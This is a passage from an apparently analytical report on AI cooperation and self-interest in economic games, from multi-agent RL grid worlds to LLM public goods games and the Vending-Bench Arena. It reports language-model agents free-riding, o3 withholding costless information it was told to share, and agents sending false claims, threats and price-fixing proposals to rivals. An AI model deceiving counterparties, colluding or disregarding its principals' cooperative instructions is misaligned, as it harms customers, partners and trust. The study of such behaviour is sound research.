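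In both games, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more, which seems to contradict the theory that patience helps cooperation. The researchers suggest that shooting in Gathering earns nothing immediately but lets the shooter collect apples undisturbed later. The theory relied on the threat of retaliation, but agents in Gathering chose their actions from what was currently in view, with no record of who had attacked whom, so a patient agent probably had little to fear.

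### The Coin Game

In the Coin Game, two agents move around a small grid where coins of two colours appear, one colour for each agent. Picking up any coin earns an agent 1 point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Taking the other agent's coin therefore always raises the taker's own score but lowers the pair's combined score by 1.

If both agents take every coin they can reach, each gets about half of them. Per coin, that is an average gain of 0.5. But a quarter of all coins are ones that belong to an agent and go to its partner, and at 2 points each they cost it 0.5. The gains cancel exactly. If both stick to their own colour, each earns 0.5 per coin with no losses. (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the result of mutual grabbing at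 −0.5, but the payoffs they list also give zero.)

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents to maximize their own scores and another 100 pairs to maximize the sum of both scores. The first group learned to take every coin, and the second learned to leave the partner's coins alone. The researchers then matched agents from the two groups. The table gives the average score of the agent named in each row.

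| | Partner trained on the sum | Partner trained on its own score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent trained on the sum | 68 | −56 |
| Agent trained on its own score | 109 | 2 |

These are prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and the agents arrived at them by learning. When an agent exploits a cooperator, it gains 41 points and its partner loses 124. When both agents try to exploit each other, each ends up with 2 points instead of 68.

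### Own reward against common reward

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of comparison in nine environments, most with five to seven agents. Each agent learned either from its own points (individual reward) or from a single reward shared by the whole group, typically the total (common reward). Common reward amounts to w = 1 for everyone. They also measured behaviour in each environment separately from the score.

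| Environment | Return, individual reward | Return, common reward | Behaviour measured | Individual | Common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 39 | 164 | Coins of own colour collected | 101 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | Apples left on the map | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | Polluted river tiles cleaned | 9 | 110 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | Gold mined | 298 | 522 |

Coins is a version of the Coin Game. A coin of the wrong colour is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to the pair, so the individual-reward agents must have taken about 60 of them to get from 101 down to 39. Both groups therefore collected about 160 coins in total, but taking coins of the wrong colour cancelled most of what the individual-reward agents earned.

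Harvest: Open resembles the fishery described earlier. A picked apple has a 2.5% chance per step of growing back if at least three others remain nearby, 0.5% if two remain, 0.1% if one remains, and no chance if none do. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets 1 point, and the patch never grows back. The self-interested agents destroyed the resource, leaving less than one apple on average, and earned about a sixth of what the common-reward agents did.

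In Clean Up, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and cleaning it earns no points. When agents learned from their own points, hardly anyone cleaned, no apples grew and the return was zero. The gap is much smaller in Coop Mining, where an agent can dig iron alone for 1 point or mine gold with others for 8 points each. The benefit of cooperating there goes directly to the agents that cooperate, so a self-interested learner can discover it. (Common reward isn't always the best setting. In Clean Up, a half-and-half mixture of own and shared reward returned 1,780.)

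In the main training runs, all the agents in a game shared one network, so they were effectively copies of each other. This didn't make them cooperate, presumably because each agent was still rewarded only for its own points. Agents with separate networks learned much the same behaviour.

Guo and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to check what kind of dilemma each environment contains. They treated agents trained on common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors, and tested groups with every proportion of the two. One line shows a cooperator's average reward as the number of cooperators among the other players rises, and a second line shows a defector's. An agent does better to defect wherever the defector's line is higher.

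If defectors score higher than cooperators when few others cooperate, the researchers call the motive fear. If defectors score higher when many others cooperate, they call it greed, which here means profiting from cooperators, not short-sightedness. Clean Up shows greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough others are cleaning, an agent does better by eating apples instead. The Harvest games show fear. An agent does better to hold back when everyone else does, but a single defector in Harvest: Open is enough to ruin everyone else's returns.

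So in Harvest the good outcome may be stable even for self-interested agents, although learners that start from random behaviour never reach it. This conclusion is tentative because the diagrams compare only two kinds of trained agent. A cleverer defector that took extra apples but never the last one in a patch might beat the cooperators. Guo and colleagues also put Coins in the fear group, where an agent with a cooperative partner does better to cooperate. But in Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, an agent with a cooperative partner scored 109 by exploiting it and 68 by cooperating.

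### Self-interested learners that do cooperate

The learners described so far all trained with partners that were no better at reciprocating than they were. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a partner designed to reciprocate. It tracks how much the other agent has gained by not cooperating. When the total passes a threshold, it defects for long enough to make the other agent's defection unprofitable, then returns to cooperating. They fixed this agent's behaviour and trained a new self-interested learner against it in the Coin Game. The learner came to cooperate, because cooperating scored higher against this partner. In the tournament, a cooperator scored 65 against it and a grabber scored 32. The same kind of learner learned to grab when its partner always cooperated or always grabbed.

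Somebody had to build that partner, though. Foerster and colleagues looked for a learning rule that would produce reciprocity by itself, and called it LOLA. Let x stand for the settings of A's policy, y for the settings of B's, and V_A and V_B for their expected scores. An independent learner changes x to raise

V_A(x, y)

which treats B as fixed. A LOLA agent changes x to raise

V_A(x, y + Δy), where Δy = η · ∂V_B(x, y)/∂y

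Δy is the change B is about to make to its policy to raise its own score, and η is the size of B's learning step. Because Δy depends on x, A can influence what B learns. If A responds to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection, B's next update makes B more cooperative, which raises A's score. A is therefore rewarded for reciprocating, even though it still gives B's payoff no weight.

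*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that two LOLA agents surprised the researchers by learning to play tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An independent learner also had an incentive to switch to LOLA. However, the basic version requires access to the partner's policy settings, which competing developers would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also made a version that estimates these settings from the partner's behaviour. LOLA also wrongly assumes that its partner is an independent learner when the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", because each agent then assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return.

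In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that self-interested learners converged on cooperation, without any special learning rule, when they played a mix of opponents. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learner and half against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. They were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

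Weis and colleagues traced the result through separate experiments. Agents trained against varied opponents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply. This makes them open to extortion. Suppose, using this report's payoffs, that agent E always defects after its opponent defects and cooperates 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every round, which earns it an average of 1.8 while E averages 3.8, because constant defection would earn it only 1. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it in roughly this way.

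The researchers then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate, within games and over the course of training, until both did. This cooperation broke down easily. The agents went back to mutual defection if the researchers told them at the start whom they were playing or removed the fixed strategies from training.

These results come from a two-player game with two moves. Seven harvesters would find it harder to cooperate, because an agent that retaliates by stripping a patch also hurts harvesters who did nothing wrong. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) looks for cooperation in richer environments by having an agent model its opponent, without changing anyone's rewards. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to language models. In its repeated stag hunt, 90% of ordinary training runs ended with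 both agents hunting hare, and the paper reports that an agent that shapes its partner's learning can overcome this kind of failure. The same skill could harm outsiders in some settings, such as when pricing algorithms use it to keep prices high.

### From grid worlds to deployed agents

The evidence that incentives cause the damage is strong within these environments. When Guo and colleagues changed the reward but kept the games and the basic learning algorithm the same, the agents' behaviour changed. The agents had no human text to imitate and received no points for hurting anyone, so neither imitation nor a direct reward for harm can explain their destructiveness. Several different learning algorithms produce similar results.

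It is unclear how often this would happen elsewhere, because the designers picked environments that reward defection. Guo and colleagues say they set the rates at which ore reappears to guarantee a social dilemma. Gathering is more informative because it was also run with enough apples, and the same learners were then fairly peaceful.

The starting point may matter even more. The argument that defection comes first depends on agents that begin by acting at random, which a language model doesn't do. If the model rewards cooperation and punishes defection often enough to satisfy 3a > 1 + 4b, a partner that learns only from its own score does better by cooperating. If the model always cooperates (a = b = 1), the same partner scores 5 a round by exploiting it and 3 by cooperating. I therefore expect the result of further training on individual scores to depend heavily on whether the models start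 out as reciprocators or as unconditional cooperators, but none of these experiments tests that.

The agents also couldn't talk, make rules or appeal to a norm, like Ostrom's subjects before she let them communicate. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than deliberation. The results apply most directly when a developer trains agents together in one environment and scores each one separately. They are much weaker evidence about a finished language model whose user tells it to look after its own interests, because that model can reason about its partner before its first move.

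## Do language models choose self-interest in economic games?

Researchers can look for a trained language model's default objective by giving it the rules of a game and asking for a move. They often use the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Four players each start with 100 points and decide whether to keep them or put them into a common pool. The pool doubles, and all four players share it equally, including anyone who contributed nothing.

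| Other players who contribute | Your points if you contribute | Your points if you keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points earns a player 50 more than contributing them in every row, but if all four players contribute, each ends with 200 points, compared with 100 if all four keep theirs. Contributing lowers the giver's payoff by 50 points and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 150, so an agent contributes only if the weight it puts on their payoffs, w, is above 1/3. Keeping the points therefore doesn't prove that an agent is hostile or indifferent to the others, since an agent with a small positive w would also keep them.

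In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had six models each play a single round of this game 100 times. The prompt called the choices Option A and Option B and didn't tell the player what to aim for. Each ordinary model had a reasoning counterpart from the same developer, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The models also played a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game with 100 points to divide.

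| Model | Public goods: trials with a contribution | Prisoner's dilemma: trials with cooperation | Dictator game: average points given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 95 | 50 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 16 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 96 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 3 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The reasoning model gave less in every pair. But DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept its points without being trained to reason, and the two models in a pair may differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. When they made it write out 15 steps before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o listed ensuring self-interest as its last step,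 although the prompt had not mentioned self-interest.

No single value of w fits these results. Points don't multiply in the dictator game, so an agent that maximises p_i + w·p_j gives nothing unless w is at least 1. Yet o1 gave away 42 points on average in that game and usually kept its points in the public goods game, where each point given does far more good. Perhaps o1 leans towards equal outcomes. Players end up equal if the dictator splits the points evenly, and also if nobody contributes in the public goods game.

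The low contributions don't look like hostility in o1's case. In another game, the model learned that its partner had failed to return a gift, and it could pay 6 points to take 30 from the partner. An agent with a competitive objective would pay if it weighted the rival's loss at more than 1/5. GPT-4o paid in 13 of 100 trials and o1 in 4. (The Gemini models paid far more often, 100 times for the ordinary one and 74 for the reasoning one, which could reflect either rivalry or enforcement of a norm.)

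Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. A group could gain at most 4,000 points beyond those it was given. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. The GPT-4o players also contributed less as the rounds went on, and in groups with two of each model, cooperation fell below 50% by the end.

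### Free-riding over fifteen rounds

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer version of the game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, so in a group of seven a player got back about 0.23 of each token it contributed. In every round, agents also chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. The prompt again set no goal.

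| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

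Llama was the only model to contribute more than 90% of its tokens. Its contribution was slightly above the average of 18.3 tokens that people gave in the original experiment. The other ordinary models gave about 70% to 75%. Figures are averages of five runs per model, except where the table lists only one run.

The claim that reasoning models free-ride fits the two o1 models, but it poorly describes o3-mini at low and medium effort, which tended to give about half its tokens regardless of what the others did. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from one run in which contributions swung widely.

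When o1-mini free-rode, it often wrote explicitly self-interested reasons, such as "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Models that cooperated more over time wrote about the group's welfare much more often. These written reasons may justify the models' choices without having caused them, and another language model sorted them into categories.

DeepSeek-V3's behavior shows why none of these results is good evidence of a fixed character. It contributed in 23% of Li and Shirado's trials but gave 72% of its tokens in this experiment, even though contributing cost it more. Here the game had repeated rounds, other players could reward generosity, and a player could give some of its tokens instead of all or none. Any of these features could explain the difference.

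### Agreement on competition, disagreement on cooperation

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, reporting 51,906 trials in total. The models played similarly in competitive games such as auctions. They all scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness, and they succeeded at similar rates in games that reward matching another player's choice. But their cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

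Most of these dilemmas lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave that number, so the last round tests whether a model cooperates only to gain in later rounds.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than half the time up to round nine, then never in the tenth and final round. A patient, self-interested agent (w = 0) would do the same if it expected its partner to reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 usually kept cooperating to the end. Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one in this report, so defecting against a cooperating partner in the final round would have earned Claude 2 more points. If Claude cooperated only out of concern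 for its partner, w would have to be at least 2/3. Affonso notes that Claude may instead not have applied the end-of-game reasoning.

The middle columns bear on a question the learning experiments left open, namely whether language models start out as reciprocators. They give a and b in the earlier condition for steady cooperation to pay, 3a > 1 + 4b. For Claude Opus 4.6 the two sides are about 2.8 and 1.2, and for Gemini 3 Pro 2.3 and 1.1, so both reward a cooperative partner. For GPT-5 Nano they are 0.06 and 1.04, so its partner should defect. (This is a rough check, because the rates pool ten different games.)

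Llama 3.3 70B's behavior in the fifteen-round game did not predict its behavior here. It was the most generous model in that game, but here it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% of the time after its partner defected.

Affonso concludes that the developer best predicts how cooperative a model is. That holds fairly well for Anthropic, whose models all have cooperation rates between 39% and 72%, but OpenAI's range from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%. Nine of the more capable models played each combination only once, and only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat and always defect, so their rates depend on that mix of opponents. The trial counts are also inconsistent, since the two parts of the experiment add up to about 57,900 trials, not 51,906.

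*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark mainly of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, is closer to Li and Shirado's one-round design. It reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. This is compatible with high cooperation over ten rounds, because repetition can change an agent's choice without changing its objective.

### Larger groups and identical agents

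In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language model agents repeatedly harvest a common resource, such as a shared fishery. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models consistently used up the resource despite good intentions. Later researchers reran the simulation in other languages and adapted it to the prisoner's dilemma, but the groups of agents stayed small because each one needs a new model call in every round.

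In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in words and then turn them into programs. The programs could play in groups of up to 256 with little computation. The researchers used words such as "selfish" or "self-interested" to request half of the strategies, and words such as "altruistic" or "collective" to request the other half.

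They then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and one of the two attitudes. Each user compared earnings with a random peer and was more likely to copy the peer's choice if the peer had earned more. The table shows where the population settled. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible result and 100% the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
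| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster if half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute. This version of the public goods game also doubles the pool, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues add that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and that other agents imitate such groups because they earn more. In a large group, selfish agents take advantage of nearly every collective agent.

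Agents instructed to serve the group didn't always coordinate well. In the shared-resource game, groups of 64 Gemini strategies reached only half of the possible welfare even when all of them came from the collective prompt. In the disaster game, collective agents often kept contributing after the group had enough, which wasted their points.

Agents built on the same model can also fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. The paper gives this example one line in a list and doesn't explain why the agents defected.

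The result is still odd in theory, because two copies that always make the same move can only earn 3 points each by cooperating or 1 point each by defecting. An agent that took this into account would cooperate. Similarity could therefore have helped these agents, but it made them abandon cooperation at the same time, so neither had a cooperative partner to return to.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

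In all of these games, a self-interested agent can have a reason to defect. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model had tasks to finish, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

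A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished work at once completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The researchers ran each of eight models five times, and then automated one side of the exchange. If a program makes all the requests, a shortfall should come from agents that don't send. If a program answers all the requests, any shortfall comes from agents that don't ask or don't submit. The results for six of the models, as a percentage of the 204 tasks, were:

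| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sending automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every condition, so it probably couldn't do the work. GPT-5-mini and o3 did nearly all of the work when a program sent the information for them, but little of it when they had to send the information themselves. A general inability to do the tasks therefore can't explain why these two models did badly in the second case.

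The evidence that o3-mini acted out of self-interest is weaker. In normal play it answered 95% of the requests it received. Its output fell by two-thirds only when the program began asking every holder for every missing piece, so the number of requests may have caused the drop.

Inattention can't explain much of o3's behaviour. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or bargaining in 39% of its private notes, and none in those of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". But nothing in the environment required trade, and an agent lost nothing by giving information away. Bargaining anyway resembles the fixed-pie error described earlier.

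Indifference to the others, combined with a habit of bargaining, fits o3's behavior better than strong rivalry does. When the researchers paid the sender 1,000 dollars per piece, o3's output nearly tripled. A task was worth 10,000 dollars and needed four pieces, so each piece was worth about 2,500 dollars to the recipient. An agent that counted each dollar a rival gained as a loss of more than 40 cents would have turned the bonus down.

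Output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini when the other agents' earnings were hidden, so comparison with others may have lowered output. But the change also removed system messages and the agents' earlier private notes, and any of the three could have contributed to the increase.

### Is defection just the right answer?

A sceptic could say that most of these experiments test arithmetic. In a one-round dilemma, keeping the points earns more whatever the others do, so a model that gives that answer has solved the problem correctly. Inferring a selfish drive from it would be as strange as judging a student's character because they wrote "defect" in an economics exam.

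The objection is serious, particularly because language models are trained on the textbooks. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters but kept the well-known payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. Li and Shirado avoided telling their models that the public goods game would repeat, partly because the literature on how to play it might influence the models. A model could still recognise either game from its structure. To measure the effect of familiarity, an experimenter would need to compare a well-known game with an equivalent one that doesn't resemble any in the literature.

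However, "correct" assumes that the goal is to maximise one's own points. Li and Shirado's prompt didn't state that goal, so the models that kept their points adopted it without being told to. They also didn't pursue it consistently. In the dictator game, o1 gave away 42 points, although the self-interested answer is zero. It also contributed to the public good more often when its starting endowment was larger. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which option earns more, so an agent that was only calculating which option earned more wouldn't have changed its answer.

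Telling a language model which goal to pursue greatly changes how much it cooperates, which suggests that it has no strong drive towards self-interest. In the public goods game, Willis and colleagues checked what each model's programs would do after every possible history of a short game with three opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5's programs cooperated in 68% of cases when the prompt asked for a collective attitude and 8% when it asked for a selfish one. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

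More specific instructions help too. Yadav and colleagues note that resources in GovSim lasted longer when the prompt included an explicit norm, such as asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In their own experiment, a three-line protocol that told agents to request, send and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. The protocol didn't change the payoffs or the overall aim, so these models must have been failing partly because they didn't turn "cooperate" into "send what others ask for".

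There is less evidence on framing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story and varied its parameters for two models. Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. Affonso planned versions with cover stories and different goals but didn't run them at scale.

The sceptic is therefore right that defection in a bare one-round game is weak evidence of a drive. It does show how a model fills in a goal that the prompt leaves out, which matters because users often leave it out. The objection doesn't apply to Yadav and colleagues' result, where the payoffs gave no reason to withhold and the models were instructed to help.

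### Does more capable mean more selfish?

Language models do not choose self-interest as a general rule. The cleanest evidence on reasoning in newer models comes from Affonso, who compared each model with extended thinking on and off against the same mix of opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time in both settings. Li and Shirado found that reasoning sharply reduced giving by models from 2024 and early 2025 in one-round games. Affonso's games mostly had ten rounds, so the results don't overturn that finding, but they show that the effect doesn't extend to every model and game.

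Larger models, if anything, cooperated more. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its smallest about 40%, while GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and GPT-5 Nano almost never. The larger models faced a different mix of opponents, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Cooperation also followed no common trend over time. Over successive releases, it fell from 50% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash models. Both developers' models became more capable over that period, so something else in their training must explain the difference.

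Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its output in their task (r = 0.16). This result doesn't support a strong relationship, but with only eight models, it can't rule out a moderate one in either direction.

The best remaining evidence for a trend comes from the large-group experiment by Willis and colleagues. The abstract of the paper's February 2026 version reports that when agents put individual gain first, newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones. The May version can't confirm this because it compares three models of roughly the same age. If the result holds, it only concerns how well models carry out a selfish instruction. A more capable model could do more damage under such an instruction without being more likely to act selfishly when it chooses for itself.

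## How do language-model agents treat rivals and customers when told to make money?

In most of the games above, an agent could only cooperate or defect. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which language models run businesses and have more options. They can lie to suppliers, threaten rivals or fix prices with them, and ignore customers who want refunds.

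Usually four agents take part. Each starts with $500 and runs a vending machine at the same location for one simulated year. The agents buy stock from outside suppliers, set their own prices and can see their rivals' prices and stock. Each pays a $2 daily fee, and an agent that fails to pay for ten days in a row is eliminated. The agents can also send each other money, products and emails. Only the recipient can see an email, so two agents can make a deal without the others knowing.

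Each agent's score is its own profit, so w = 0 in the earlier formula. The agents still have a reason to harm each other because they compete for the same customers, but they can all earn more if they cooperate by not undercutting each other's prices. The score gives no direct weight to customers or suppliers.

### The wording of the instructions

An agent that lies after its principal tells it to win by any means is at least partly following orders. So the exact instruction matters, and it seems to have varied between rounds.

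The largest study of the Arena is *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told their agents to operate the business profitably and gave no instructions for or against deception or collusion. They checked this in 58 archived requests to the models. Of the 52 that software could read, none contained a term related to deception or collusion.

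Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the task as making as much money as possible in a year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says the mission in a July 2026 round was to make more money than the other models. If that is accurate, those agents were told to compete as well as being scored on their own earnings. The headline of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, about a round with Claude Opus 4.6, adds "at all costs", but the article quotes no such instruction.

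In some rounds, the agents were reportedly told to do "whatever it takes". An agent could easily read that as permission to lie, though a search for words about deception or collusion wouldn't find it. None of the reported instructions was to lie or form a cartel, but only the plain instruction to run a profitable business gives good evidence of what the models do by default.

### Misconduct in 2,583 emails

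Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 simulated year-long runs, which had 79 participants in total, drawn from 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide up customers, or a false factual claim, whether or not the sender acted on it. In one of these emails, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that both charge $2.50 for snacks and sodas and $3 for water.

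Ordinary competition didn't count, so an agent could cut its prices by any amount. Joint orders placed with suppliers didn't count either, because a few vending machines have no power over a large wholesaler.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the emails without knowing which models had written them, and a program then checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. By this method, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 16.6%. Every run contained at least one, and 59 of the 79 participants sent one. About 65% of the misaligned emails were false factual claims and about 21% were collusion. The rate depends a good deal on how one counts:

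| Emails counted as misaligned | Share of all emails |
| --- | --- |
| Main method | 12.6% |
| Same method with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge | 11.5% |
| Same method with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge | 10.4% |
| Only those that all three judges flagged | 7.4% |
| Those that at least one judge flagged | 16.6% |
| Main method without false factual claims | 4.4% |

Even without the false claims, misconduct appeared in 17 of the 20 runs.

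The judges may be missing some misaligned emails. One of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, and the main judge agreed on 46, but it caught only four of the seven that the researcher considered misaligned. Correcting for this gives a misalignment rate of 18.7%, but the interval is wide, from 6.7% to 55.7%, largely because the correction relies on only seven emails.

### Were the false claims lies?

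Most of the false claims were about supposed dealings between the agents, such as a payment or a delivery. An agent that says it has paid when it hasn't may be lying, or it may have lost track of its own actions during a very long simulation.

To check for bad intent, Li and colleagues had the judge read the agent's reasoning from just before it sent each email. Reasoning was available for 218 of the misaligned emails, 131 of which made false factual claims. The judge found explicit confirmation of a bad intention in none of those 131 and in 33 of the other 87, mostly for collusion.

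One explanation is that many of the false claims were honest mistakes. An agent planning a cartel has to think about prices and partners, so its plan is likely to show up in its reasoning, but an agent that misremembers a payment has no such plan. The other explanation is that the evidence is incomplete, because the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. The figure of 33 is therefore a minimum. The same audit found 69 emails that had passed as harmless although the reasoning behind them showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something.

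Carelessness also contributed to the false claims. Agents could check their past payments in a bank ledger, and they had read it within the previous simulated day in 73% of the cases where they made a false claim about a payment. No tool listed past deliveries between agents, so they had to rely on their notes and memory to make claims about deliveries. Agents checked at least one claim right before sending in only about a fifth of the emails that contained checkable claims.

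Li and colleagues argue that the agents were capable of doing what they wrote. When agents promised to send money or goods, they kept 57% of the promises made in misaligned emails and 32% of those made in neutral ones. This is good evidence that the shady deals were more than talk, although it rests on only 58 promises. It provides little evidence about the false claims, since an agent can carry out a new promise and still misremember an old payment.

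Excluding false claims that the audit did not confirm as intentional lowers the misaligned share from 12.6% to 7.5%. The lower figure is probably the better measure of how often agents try to cheat each other, but even an unintentional false statement about a payment causes trouble for the business that receives the email.

### When misconduct was more likely

An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if the recipient had recently sent it one. The odds rose by a factor of 1.65 (interval 1.25 to 2.18), which would raise a 12.6% chance of misalignment to about 19%. The factor was still 1.42 when the researchers compared each agent only with itself, so the effect can't be due entirely to some agents being worse than others. It looks like the reciprocity in the repeated games, but the researchers only observed these exchanges, so something else about the dispute may have caused both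 emails.

Low stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58 (interval 1.09 to 2.29), but this result is less secure. The factor is 1.36 with Gemini's labels and 1.31 with GPT's, and both intervals are consistent with no effect. It falls to 1.10 if only the emails flagged by all three judges count. In an exploratory breakdown, manipulation rose sharply and false claims barely increased, so agents short of stock may have been pressuring rivals who had some, but that breakdown is based on few cases.

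Falling revenue did not predict misconduct. The estimate is based on only 196 emails, and its interval runs from 0.28 to 2.45, so revenue could still have a considerable effect in either direction.

The odds of misconduct fell by about 10% with every 30 simulated days, which is the opposite of what backward induction predicts for a game with a known end. Perhaps agents test their rivals early and then settle into a routine. Badly behaved agents may also have gone bankrupt sooner, but that can't fully explain the decline, because it also appears within individual agents.

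Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a model's capability and its rate of misaligned emails. They ranked capability by profit when running a machine alone, and compared only 12 of the models, so a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. Stronger models didn't single out weaker ones either. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did the judging, had the highest rate, so it evidently didn't judge its own emails leniently. Some models sent very few emails, one of them only 21, so the exact order of the models' rates means little.

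The 12 models made $1,447 on average when competing in the Arena and $3,076 when operating alone. Li and colleagues don't attribute the difference to misconduct, and having to share customers would reduce profits by itself.

### The round of July 2026

Andon Labs' July round, with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, is more informative than aggregate rates about how a deal between agents forms and breaks down. According to TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

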